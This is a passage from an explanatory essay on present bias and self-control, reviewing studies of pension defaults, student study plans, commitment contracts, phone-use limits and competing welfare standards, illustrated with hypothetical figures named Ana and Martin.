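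Procrastination is a natural explanation, but hassle could produce the same result. If people have to fill in the form whatever they decide, they can no longer avoid the hassle by putting off saving. There is direct evidence that hassle matters. When two employers let people join by ticking a box, with a contribution rate and investments the firm had already chosen, participation among those who had not yet joined rose by 10 to 20 percentage points within three months.

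Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tried to distinguish between these causes by randomly assigning employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, the same effect as adding 50% to whatever they saved. After further tests, the researchers attributed this mainly to present bias and to the mental effort of thinking through different ways to save.

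Present-biased people can keep putting off the small chore of joining a pension plan, just as gym members put off cancelling. The temptation to spend the money, on a holiday for example, seems less important here. If employees wanted the cash badly enough to stay out of the plan, we would expect more of them to opt out when the firm enrols them. Automatic enrolment also helps people who forget to join, so we can't infer from its success how many people forget.

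### Deadlines and goals for students

An employer can pay into Ana's pension without her doing anything, but she has to learn Portuguese herself. Students have to follow their study plans every evening, so researchers have tried to help them with deadlines, goals and timetables.

In a 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch looked at 99 professionals who had to write three papers for a course at MIT. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, people chose their own deadlines and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. They had nothing to gain from choosing early dates, since they could hand in a paper before it was due. Yet most of them set deadlines before the end of the course, which suggests they were at least partly aware that they would procrastinate.

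However, they did not set the best possible deadlines. The class with evenly spaced deadlines got slightly higher grades, about 89 compared with 86. In a second experiment, 60 students proofread three dull texts over three weeks. Those with a deadline every week found the most errors, those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest, and those who set their own fell in between. Both experiments were small, and a lecturer can more easily set a deadline for a paper than for an aspiration like Ana's.

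Small studies of goals have produced even more impressive results, which larger studies did not reproduce. In 2010, Dominique Morisano and colleagues had 85 struggling students at McGill University spend about two hours either writing about their goals and how to reach them or, in the control group, taking a personality test. The grades of those who wrote about their goals rose by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the control group's, a very large effect for such a short exercise. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic (2019), in *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging*, tested a very similar online exercise at the University of Toronto. It did not improve grades, and neither did any of the other exercises and coaching programmes they tested on nearly 25,000 students over five years. They could rule out average effects larger than 0.07 standard deviations.

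Goals may work better when they are about specific tasks rather than results. Damon Clark, David Gill, Victoria Prowse and Mark Rush ran experiments with nearly 4,000 American college students. Students who set a goal for how many practice exams to do completed more of them than the control group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and did slightly better in the course. Setting a goal for their grade had no clear effect on other students. One likely reason is that a student can do a practice exam tonight, whereas a student who wants a better grade still has to work out what to do next, and may not find out until the end of term that she has not done enough.

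### Timetables that students did not keep

*Low-Touch Attempts to Improve Time Management among Traditional and Online College Students* (Oreopoulos, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed comparison of planned and actual study. It covered 3,581 students at two campuses of the University of Toronto and 6,065 at Western Governors University, an online college where the average student was 35 and most had full-time jobs.

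Students in an economics course at Toronto got a small amount of credit for spending half an hour or more planning their study time. They first read that the university recommended 20 to 30 hours of study a week outside class, and chose a weekly target. Then they entered their classes, paid work and sleep in a calendar and added times to study. They could not finish until the study hours matched their target. For the rest of the year, most of them received text messages from an older student with study tips and questions about how they were getting on. The control group took a personality test instead of planning.

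Before a planning exercise, students at the main campus expected to study 18.6 hours a week, and those at the smaller campus 15.6. Students who made timetables scheduled 7 hours more than they had expected at the main campus and 9.5 more at the smaller one. During the term, they fell short of their timetables by 8.2 and 9.5 hours, shortfalls at least as large as the increases.

The planners reported studying about 1.7 hours more a week than the control group, but they also fell further short of their plans because those plans were more ambitious. Students in the control group missed their own expectations by only 3.3 and 2.4 hours. A larger gap between plan and action is therefore not always a worse result, since people can also close the gap by planning less.

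The extra study seems to have been real. Only about half the students answered the follow-up survey, and the planners might have exaggerated to please the researchers. But in a second experiment a year later, 70% answered, and the researchers asked them to account for everything they had done the day before. Planners had studied about 15 minutes longer that day than the control group, which over a week adds up to about the same increase as in the first experiment.

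Even so, their grades did not improve. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that students who study ten more hours a week have average grades only 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher, so 1.7 more hours would add less than one point. Students at Western Governors received similar help through their calendars and phones, but they logged in no more often and earned no more credits.

Planning also did little for students on free online courses. René Kizilcec and colleagues tested planning prompts and other short exercises on about a quarter of a million people taking 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. They reported in 2020 that the planning prompts made students more active in the first few weeks but no more likely to finish. Earlier trials in a handful of courses had led them to expect much larger effects.

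### Why the students fell short

Lack of time does not explain much of the shortfall at Toronto. After classes, paid work, travel and sleep, the median student had more than 90 hours a week left and studied for 12. Meals and other necessities took some of that time, but on a far more cautious estimate the median student still had 41 hours. At Western Governors, where students had less time, the planning exercise did no more for students without jobs than for those who worked full time.

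Forgetting is not a good explanation either. Students received reminders shortly before some of the study sessions in their calendars, and about 80% of the planners at Toronto replied to at least one message from their coach.

Perhaps the plans were bad. Patterson and Pope (2017) suggest in *Overcoming the Planning Fallacy* that students may underestimate the other demands on their time and set aside too little time for study. The Toronto exercise should have helped, because students had to enter their other commitments first. But it also told them how much the university thought they should study and urged them to reconsider the importance of studying. Some may have scheduled the hours they thought a good student would put in, even if they never intended to study that much.

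Some students also changed their minds. Oreopoulos and Petronijevic asked about expected grades at the beginning and end of term, and found that students who discovered they needed to work harder for a good grade generally settled for a lower one instead. Those who discovered that they could get the same grade with less work cut back. A student who decides that a B is good enough has fallen short of her original plan, but she may be content with the result.

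Temptation probably explains part of the remaining gap. In the fifth year of the Toronto experiments, students studied five to eight hours a week less than they had intended, which Oreopoulos and Petronijevic take as a sign of procrastination or some other behavioural barrier. But they did not measure procrastination directly, and they accept that overconfidence or poor time management could have the same effect. They estimate that closing the gap completely would raise average grades by only about 3.5 percentage points, so students, like late pension savers, may lose less than they think by falling short of their plans.

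### How many intentions people carry out

Researchers who study failed plans choose things that people find hard. Across a wider range of behaviour, people carry out about half of their intentions, according to Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review, which found the 47% failure rate for the median study. Similarly, in 2023 Katharina Feil and colleagues combined studies of about 30,000 people and found that just under half of those who intended to be physically active did not manage it.

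When researchers strengthen people's intentions, behaviour changes a little over half as much as the intentions do. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 such experiments in 2006 and found that intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Intentions had less effect on behaviour that people had little control over, and on behaviour that people tend to do often enough and in similar enough circumstances to form a habit.

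The Toronto timetables did worse than this average. They raised planned study by 7 to 9.5 hours a week and actual study by 1.7 hours, about a fifth as much. A poor result is likely with studying, because students do it several times a week and have old habits to overcome. Oreopoulos and colleagues point out that making a concrete plan has helped people to vote or get a flu vaccination, which they need to do only once, but has not got them to the gym more often. Joining a pension plan also needs doing only once, which may be why a deadline or a simpler form helps so much with saving, while months of text messages barely affect how long students study.

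Counting how many people kept to their plans also makes people look less reliable than they are when the plan is for an amount. Students in Toronto's control group studied for about 17 hours a week at the main campus and 14 at the smaller one, about three hours less than they had expected. On average, they did more than four fifths of the work they had planned. If Ana plans five Portuguese lessons a week and does four, a researcher who asks only whether she kept to her plan will group her with someone who did none.

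## Commitment devices and other help against temptation

If Ana expects to give in to the videos at eight on Monday, she could ask her husband on Sunday to change the password to her account. This would be a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises her own later choices. Someone who expected to study anyway would gain nothing from it, and it could get in her way if she had a good reason to change her plans. So people who give up options and get nothing else in return presumably foresee temptation.

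People often get more from a commitment device than the restriction itself. A pension account that locks up their money may also save them tax, and a savings account may keep money away from a spouse. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, therefore counts only "pure" restrictions, those without such benefits, as commitment. People who refuse even a pure restriction may still be tempted. A naive person may be badly tempted and see no need for help, while a sophisticated person may see the need but think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

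### Why so few people tie their own hands

Present bias seems to imply that people will want commitment devices, but very few are on the market. Laibson points out that even stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts, was the idea of two professors and a student. In experiments, usually only a minority accept commitment, and they will rarely pay much for it.

Laibson's explanation is that a commitment prevents procrastination but also stops people from choosing a convenient time. Suppose someone has to spend an hour on a chore, such as joining a pension plan, and loses $5 for every day she puts it off. The hour costs her between $0 and $40, depending on how busy she is, and she learns the amount only on the day. She knows that her β is 0.7.

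If she commits herself to doing the chore tomorrow, it costs her $20 on average. If she doesn't commit, she waits for a day when the hour costs less than about $14.70. In Laibson's model, the chore then costs her about $16 on average, including the losses from delay. Someone with no present bias would wait for a day when the hour costs less than $20, and the chore would cost them $15 on average. Her bias therefore costs her only about $1, and committing to tomorrow would cost her another $4.

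She would want the deadline if each day of delay cost her between about $11 and $37. Below that range she prefers to stay flexible, and above it she would do the chore tomorrow anyway. If she is partly naive and expects her β to be 0.85, the range shrinks to between about $15 and $27. The deadline is never worth more than about $2 to her, so she would refuse a contract that took $5 worth of money or trouble to set up.

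The result depends on the kind of task. Flexibility is valuable to someone with a one-time chore that she can fit into a quiet day, but probably less valuable to a smoker who thinks every cigarette is a mistake. Laibson accepts that people will want commitment devices in some circumstances, and expects them to be most likely to want ones that are free or nearly free.

People may also get help without looking for it. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, suggests that people join organisations whose members have done well in the past, and that some of these organisations restrict what their members can do. Even a naive person could benefit, for example by choosing an employer because its older workers seem comfortable, without realising that its pension rules are the reason.

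### Deposits, locked accounts and penalties

Two of the best-known trials asked people to tie up or risk their own money. In the Philippines, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank clients an account that restricted access to their savings. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a contract under which they would lose a deposit if they failed to quit. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) report in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that 28% of the bank clients and 11% of the smokers accepted. Economists generally regard both trials as successes, but even if every smoker who accepted had quit because of the contract, it would have helped only about one in nine of those offered it.

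People who do accept may choose a commitment that is too weak. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2019) describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes could open an account that committed them to saving in instalments. They chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The offer led to a large average increase in bank savings, but 55% of those who opened an account failed to keep to their plan and lost money. According to John, the penalties may have been too small to overcome their self-control problems.

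Partly naive people are especially likely to make this mistake. Ana's gym session takes 6 units of effort and later brings 8 units of better health. Because her β is 0.5, the session is worth −2 to her when the time comes, so an immediate penalty has to be more than 2 to get her to go. If she expects her β to be 0.7, she thinks the session will be worth −0.4, and a penalty of 0.5 looks sufficient. She signs up, skips the session and pays the penalty. A completely naive person wouldn't have signed up, and a sophisticated one would have chosen a larger penalty.

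Commitment worked better in a trial at the headquarters of a large American company. In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) paid some of 1,000 employees $10 per visit to the company gym, for up to three visits a week over four weeks. Attendance doubled, and the researchers estimate that at least 70% of the increase was new exercise rather than exercise people would have done elsewhere.

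When the payments ended, the researchers offered half of these employees a contract in which they could put up their own money and promise to keep using the gym for two more months. If they broke the promise, the money would go to charity. Among employees who didn't get this offer, only a quarter of the increase in exercise remained in the first month, and most of that was gone by the second. Those who got the offer kept half of the increase for the two months, and the researchers could still detect an effect a year after the payments ended.

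These averages include everyone who was offered a contract, although only 12% signed one. Among employees who had visited the gym at least once during the paid month, 22% signed. Either the people who signed exercised far more than they otherwise would have, or the offer also encouraged some who turned it down.

It is less clear why they signed. Employees who had exercised regularly before the study were about as likely to want a contract as anyone else, though they had no obvious need for one. Royer and colleagues suggest that a contract may save people some of the effort of self-control, just as Ana might pay to have the videos blocked even though she would have studied anyway. The researchers also found some evidence that overoptimism about future exercise makes people more likely to sign, which would be surprising if people signed mainly because they knew their own weaknesses.

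### People who commit to more exercise and to less

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people accept commitments because they foresee temptation. They gave 1,248 members of a Midwestern gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 12 visits in the next four weeks. Nobody can make more money by choosing the conditional $80, so economists would normally assume that the people who choose it want to make themselves exercise. But the researchers separately offered the same people $80 only if they made 11 or fewer visits. They also offered 849 of them similar contracts with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

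| Threshold over four weeks | Accepted the contract to go more | Accepted the contract to go less | Share of those accepting "more" who also accepted "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Someone might have a good reason to accept one of these contracts. A student who goes to the gym to avoid her essays might want to go less often. But no self-control problem calls for both contracts at the same threshold, since each penalises what the other rewards. People who wanted to go more were more likely than others to accept a contract to go less. If everyone who accepted were trying to control themselves, people who wanted to go more should have been less likely to accept it.

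People may sign commitment contracts they don't want because it is hard to work out what a contract is worth to them. When few people want a contract, even occasional mistakes can make it look more popular than it is. If 5% of people want one and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly, about 14% will sign. Some people may also sign because they like to say yes, or because they assume that researchers wouldn't offer them something useless.

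Carelessness doesn't explain much of why people accepted contracts to go less. About 95% of participants answered two arithmetic questions correctly, and acceptance fell only from 31% to 30% when the researchers left out everyone who had failed a check on attention or understanding. Nor did people simply misread "fewer" as "more", because the more often they expected to go, the less likely they thought they were to meet the conditions of a contract to go less.

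Carrera and colleagues also measured people's awareness of temptation by how much they would give up for a payment per visit. As with Acland and Levy's coupons, people who will give up more than they expect to earn must value the encouragement as well as the money. By this measure, members valued each additional visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. They also overestimated how often they would go. The researchers estimate an average β of 0.55, while members expected it to be 0.84, so they foresaw only about a third of their bias.

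People who valued encouragement more were only very slightly keener on the contracts, but they should have been much keener if people accepted contracts because they were aware of temptation. Even those who accepted a contract to go more and refused the one to go less did not value encouragement more than the rest.

An experiment within the study provides stronger evidence. In its later rounds, the researchers showed a random half of the participants a graph of their past visits and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. These people lowered their forecasts and valued encouragement about three times as much, but they were 8 percentage points less likely to accept a contract to go more. This makes sense if they realised that they might miss the target even with $80 at stake.

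The 12-visit contract added about 3.5 visits over the four weeks among people who wanted it, but 35% of them missed the target and lost the $80. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contract left those who took it worse off by an average of $18.69, judged by the preferences they held in advance. Paying every member $1.90 a visit would have raised average attendance just as much, with larger health benefits and less effort. These welfare estimates depend on assumptions about the burden and benefits of exercise, and a better-designed contract might help people more.

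We therefore can't conclude from the 49% who accepted the 12-visit contract that about half of gym members know they have a self-control problem. Some who accepted were making a mistake, and some who refused may have understood themselves well enough to know that the contract wouldn't work.

### Limits on phone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, think that mistakes and politeness are less likely to explain their results than those from gym contracts. Signing a gym contract is a single unfamiliar decision, while people who limit their phone use can see how the limit works and decide every day whether to keep it. In 2020, the researchers had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day.

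To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people used the apps 56 minutes less a day than the control group, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three weeks. Using the apps less seems to make people want them less later.

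To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. When someone reached a limit, her phone closed the app. Most versions of the limit let her get more time after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, and one version allowed no extension. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. People didn't have to set limits and earned nothing by doing so, but 89% set limits low enough to have restricted their earlier use. Over 12 weeks, the group used the apps 22 minutes less a day on average, a reduction of 16%.

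People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Those who said they wanted to cut down, and those who scored higher on an addiction questionnaire, tended to use the limits most. Carrera and colleagues had found hardly any such relationship for gym contracts, so take-up seems to be better evidence of self-knowledge for these limits than for gym contracts. That self-knowledge was still incomplete, since people in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future app use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

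Temptation accounts for more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because using the apps today makes them more attractive tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues estimate that without any self-control problems, people would eventually use the apps for 48 minutes less a day, or 31% less. The estimate depends on their model's assumptions, but most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

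The effect of temptation also varied widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report that temptation added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. The limits made people report fewer signs of addiction but did not clearly improve their overall well-being.

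The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual, and short videos have since become much more popular. The 2026 brief restates the original results, and its authors are preparing a study comparing different waiting times with the same data, so neither is an independent replication. The closest separate evidence they discuss is a smaller, earlier experiment by Hoong, who encouraged people to use similar tools and also found signs of substantial self-control problems.

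### How long the help lasts

Many programmes try to help people exercise without restricting their choices. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) compared 53 such programmes, each designed by teams of scientists and lasting four weeks, among about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, every programme included planning workouts, text reminders and very small rewards, and most added something else. The researchers counted gym visits during the programme and for ten weeks afterwards.

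During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful programme gave people a small bonus for returning after a missed workout. The control group went only 1.48 times a week, as Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism*, so this programme added 0.4 visits a week, or one every two and a half weeks. Behavioural practitioners, public health academics and members of the public had all predicted effects about ten times as large as the real ones.

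Only 8% of the programmes, or about four of the 53, had a measurable effect after they ended. Collins calculates that with about a thousand people in each programme, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.32 visits a week. Milkman and colleagues may therefore have missed some small lasting effects, but probably not many large ones. The participants had signed up for a programme to build exercise habits, so they should have been easier to help than most people.

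Payments had similarly short-lived effects in the other trials. Six weeks after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to use their phones less, about a fifth of the reduction remained. Royer and colleagues' contracts are an encouraging exception, but only 12% of employees signed one. The phone limits worked for as long as people kept them, and in the last weeks of the experiment 78% still had limits that restricted their use.

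People are much more likely to accept help when it costs them less. In the studies that Carrera and colleagues collected, an average of 22% of people accepted a contract with a penalty when they had to risk their own money, and 47% did when the researchers supplied it. Far more people set phone limits, which were free, but they chose limits they could get around and often got around them. Keeping strictly to the limits would have cut their phone use by about 53 minutes a day, more than twice the actual reduction.

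The researchers had also guided people through setting the limits and encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal amount of use. Most phones and large platforms already offer similar tools, but Allcott and colleagues report that few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus. People who would accept help against temptation may therefore never look for it.

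## Whether the long-run wish is the one that counts

Carrera and colleagues calculated that a gym contract had left people worse off, judged by the preferences those people held in advance. Many economists who study present bias use the same standard, and so does anyone who calls Ana's evening of videos a failure. But at eight on Monday Ana wants to watch videos, and that preference is hers as much as the one she had on Sunday. Ericson and Laibson call such preferences "present-focused" because the word "bias" assumes the behaviour is a mistake, and they list which welfare standard to use among the field's open questions.

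The usual argument for siding with Ana's aspiration to speak Portuguese has three premises:

- She endorses the aspiration on reflection.
- She holds it at most times, and wavers only when the videos are within reach.
- She regrets departing from it.

If all this is true, the argument goes, she is better off when she acts on the aspiration.

### Reflection and majorities

On Sunday Ana can think about the whole year, which is a good reason to take her plan seriously. But she isn't tired yet, and she doesn't have to open the grammar book. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two positions on which choice to trust. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is made at a distance from the reward. Others trust the later one because they think people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Ana's choices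 alone cannot show which position is right.

Asking Ana which of her choices should count doesn't settle the matter. She would have to answer before Monday evening, so she would be judging in advance, as she was when she made her plan. We could then ask why that answer should count, and ask the same about every further answer. Critics of Frankfurt had a similar worry about ever higher orders of desire.

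Passing moods also affect choices people make in advance. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, in which people chose a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. What people want on reflection may therefore depend on when they reflect.

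O'Donoghue and Rabin rely more on the fact that people hold their long-run preferences at most times. They imagine a period before the first decision, in which the person has nothing to choose and gives every later period equal weight. Her preferences in that period are the long-run criterion. If there is no ordinary discounting, an activity is worth its benefits minus its costs, regardless of when they arrive. Monday's lesson has a cost of 8 units for Ana and a benefit of 10, so by this criterion it is worth 2, and she should study.

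They find this natural because people with self-control problems pursue immediate gratification day by day, and each day's choice conflicts with what the person wants for that day at every other time. But the fact that someone holds a wish most of the time is weak support for it by itself. Ana is in favour of studying at all the times when she doesn't have to do it, and would rather not in the one hour when she does.

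### What Ana prefers at every moment

O'Donoghue and Rabin also discuss a test that avoids choosing between moments. Under this test, one outcome is better than another if the person prefers it from every moment's point of view. Economists call this a Pareto comparison, after the rule that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. An outcome that passes is clearly better, but O'Donoghue and Rabin complain that the test often cannot rank two outcomes even when the person much prefers one of them at almost every moment. For example, it cannot rank studying and watching videos on Monday, because at eight o'clock the lesson is worth −0.5 to Ana.

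The test works better when applied to a whole week. Suppose Ana compares five lessons with none, her β is still 0.75, and all the benefits come after Friday. At eight on Monday, that evening's lesson is worth −0.5 to her, but each of the other four is worth 1.5, so the week is worth 5.5. On later evenings the week is worth even more, because some of the effort is over and its benefits are still to come. So every evening she would rather skip that evening's lesson, but she also prefers a week of lessons to a week without any.

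This seems to me the best argument for her aspiration, because it uses the preferences she has while the videos are tempting her. It assumes that by Friday she no longer minds the effort she made earlier in the week. Bernheim and Rangel object that nobody can test such assumptions, since people cannot choose their past. If Ana still minded past effort as much as present effort, the week would be worth −2.5 to her on Friday. But few people feel that way about an hour of grammar they did on Tuesday.

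### Counting every choice unless there is an error

Bernheim and Rangel propose to judge welfare by people's choices, without asking what preferences lie behind them. On their rule, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses each, they accept that the two are unranked. They prove that the rule never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. They also prove that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

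Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options, for example because she overlooked or forgot something, or made a wrong forecast. American visitors to Britain often step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would conclude that they want to be hit by a car. For Bernheim and Rangel, the mistake is in how a person understands her options, not in what she chooses given that understanding.

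The three standards disagree about Ana, even though her preferences are the same throughout.

| Comparison | Long-run criterion | Preferred at every moment | Bernheim and Rangel, counting every choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying or watching videos on Monday | Studying | No ranking | No ranking |
| Five lessons or none this week | Five lessons | Five lessons | No ranking |

Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not rank the two weeks, because Ana can end up with no lessons by deciding each evening separately, even though five were available. They suggest that one might ignore decisions people make in stages and count only those that settle a whole plan at once. The best plan is then the one the person prefers at the start, which agrees with the long-run criterion if the start comes before the temptation. But Ana decides one evening at a time, so this refinement leaves out most of her choices.

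Their rule favours the aspiration more if she is naive. Suppose she skips the gym because she is sure she will go tomorrow, and then never goes. She thought she was choosing tomorrow over today, but her real options were today or not at all. Her forecast was wrong, so we have grounds for leaving that choice out. Acland and Levy's participants predicted at least twice as many gym visits as they made, which suggests that many skipped sessions involve an error like this. We have no such grounds if she foresees exactly what she will do and still stays at home.

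### Whether there is a consistent person underneath

Bernheim and Rangel's work belongs to behavioural welfare economics, which tries to say what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Many economists in the field go further and try to work out what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, then treat that as her true preference. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and they see no reason to believe such an agent exists.

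They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who tends to take whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the relevant information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But perhaps no principle of reasoning determines how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, he may be unable to conclude that either option is better but still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he would make no error by taking it. Removing every mistake from Joe's thinking might therefore still leave him without a consistent preference.

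The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought Joe's preference was clearer than this, because if Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that Joe regrets the cake when he is looking at his waistline in a mirror. If he had brought too little money to the cafeteria, he might have regretted there that he could afford only the fruit. If we asked Joe which setting brings out his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

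*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists do not need an inner agent. They can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to the process by which the person reasons. This avoids the implausible psychology, but it doesn't tell us which attitude the person should give up. Ana would be equally consistent whether she gave up Portuguese or the videos.

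Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach. An adviser who needs a consistent set of preferences can tidy up inconsistent ones, much as an economist who studies commuting may have to assign one home to someone who has two. The adviser should not claim to have discovered what the person really wanted. On this view, setting β to 1 may be a useful convention, but it does not reveal Ana's true preferences.

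Sugden, one of the three, thinks people's opportunities matter more fundamentally than their welfare, so the aim should be to give Ana good options and respect what she does with them. Bernheim (2021) answers these criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* and argues that Sugden's alternative has its own limitations. The critique of the inner agent seems to me to succeed against the claim that people always have one true preference under their inconsistent ones. It is weaker against the comparison of five lessons with none, which uses only preferences Ana actually has, provided she keeps them from one evening to the next.

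### Aspirations that come from other people

Ana may want to speak Portuguese because her husband's family expects it. That alone doesn't justify dismissing the aspiration, since people learn most of their ambitions from others. We should ask whether she would keep it if she understood where it came from and nobody would think less of her for dropping it. Many people who took up music because their parents insisted would still want to play under those conditions.

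An aspiration that a person states only to look good is no evidence of what she wants. Some of the Toronto students' study targets may have been like this. A person may turn down a free, convenient lesson for reasons other than insincerity, but if she keeps accepting lessons that nobody else knows about, she probably does want to learn.

### Regretting too much virtue

The argument for favouring the aspiration usually assumes that people regret indulgence. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) studied people with the opposite problem, who find it hard to spend money on pleasure even when they can afford it. The researchers surveyed airport travellers and offered them a choice of lottery prizes, either a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet dinner, or cash of equal or greater value. Some of the prizes were real and others were hypothetical.

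A substantial minority chose the luxury, even though a winner could have used the cash to buy it. They typically explained that they would otherwise spend the money on necessities. They were committing themselves to indulgence, just as Ana might commit herself to study. People were more likely to choose the luxury when the prize was further in the future or they had less chance of winning it.

In *Repenting Hyperopia* ("hyperopia" means farsightedness), Keinan and Kivetz propose that guilt about indulgence fades over time, while the feeling of having missed out persists and may grow. In one study, people read about someone who had worked and someone who had gone to a celebration instead, and judged which of them felt more regret. The choice was described as having happened either yesterday or twenty years ago. In other studies, people reported regrets about their own lives, including how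 they had spent a winter break. Keinan and Kivetz found that regret about the virtuous choice was greater when more time had passed.

*Remedying Hyperopia*, by Keinan and Kivetz, reports that anticipated regret had a similar effect on spending. In field experiments at a shopping mall and at Thanksgiving, people who thought about what they would regret in the distant future bought more pleasurable things and fewer practical ones.

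Keinan and Kivetz accept that longtime smokers and compulsive shoppers have good reason to regret their indulgence. Their claim is about everyday choices between work and pleasure, and is not really an objection to siding with the long-run wish. Someone who chooses the massage so that she can't spend the money on bills is acting on a long-run wish for more pleasure. Present bias might even explain why she needs to commit herself. If she feels guilty when she pays for a holiday and enjoys it only months later, she may put off booking it for years. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019), in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*, also question equating self-control with giving up pleasure.

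These studies show that the option that sounds more responsible is not always the one a person wants in the long run. An adviser who assumed that everyone wants to save more and work harder would make some people's lives worse by their own standards.

### What regret can show

Regret has the same weakness as a plan, because people also feel it at a particular moment. Suppose a lesson would take Ana 8 units of effort and bring only 6 units of benefit, so it is not worth doing even by the long-run criterion. If she skips it on Monday, she is right to, but on Tuesday she may still wish she had done it, because the effort would be over and the benefits still to come. For the same reason, people tend to wish the next day that they had done whatever was hard at the time.

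If Keinan and Kivetz are right, people looking back many years later often wish they had chosen pleasure instead. Researchers who ask only once will get an answer that depends partly on when they ask. Keinan and Kivetz's question about the celebration also measured what people believe about other people's regret, and those beliefs may reflect the familiar idea that nobody on their deathbed wishes they had spent more time at the office.

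Regret is better evidence when researchers ask about it several times and include people who made each choice. If people who skipped their lessons regret it the next day, a year later and ten years later, while those who studied rarely regret studying, the timing of the question can hardly explain the difference. The evidence would be stronger still if people who felt regret chose differently the next time, when they had to make the effort again.

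### The man who wants to write a novel

Martin is 50. He has said since he was 30 that he wants to write a novel, and his friends believe he means it. He has a steady job and most evenings free, but he has never finished a chapter.

Suppose a man has believed for twenty years, on reflection, that a novel would be a fine thing to have written, and regrets on his birthday that he hasn't started. He appears to satisfy every premise of the argument for siding with the aspiration. But all this could be true of someone who would be delighted to wake up and find the book finished, yet would hate writing it. If an evening's writing brings him 8 units of displeasure and 7 of benefit, he is better off on the sofa even if he has no present bias.

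But an evening's writing might bring him 10 units, as studying does for Ana. Then present bias, together with a belief that next year will be less busy, could easily produce the same twenty years of writing nothing. That record fits both explanations, so applying the views to him requires more evidence.

| View | Verdict if Martin has only talked | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run criterion | Open, because he may want the book without wanting the work | Choices about future evenings that he makes knowing what writing is like |
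| Preferred at every moment | Open for the same reason | While tempted to skip an evening, he would still rather have a year of writing than a year without |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Not writing is better, if he would choose it in advance as well | He gives up money or holiday to make himself write, or he kept waiting for a quieter year that never came |
| Infante and colleagues | He may have no single true preference, so others should keep the opportunity open and respect what he does | A principle of reasoning that leads him to the same answer wherever he is |

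Bernheim and Rangel's verdict depends most on the details. If Martin once took unpaid leave to write and then watched television, his choices conflict and their rule gives no ranking. If he kept putting the novel off because he wrongly expected more free time, those choices rest on bad forecasts and may not count against the novel. But this excuse weakens with repetition, since after twenty years he has had plenty of chances to learn that next year will be busy too.

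I wouldn't conclude from what Martin says that his wish to write the novel is the one that counts. His reluctance may reflect something that his ambition doesn't, as Arpaly thinks Emily's did when she quit chemistry. But it would be just as hasty to conclude from how he spends his evenings that he never wanted to write, because small postponements can add up to a loss he would have refused if he had faced all of it on any one evening.

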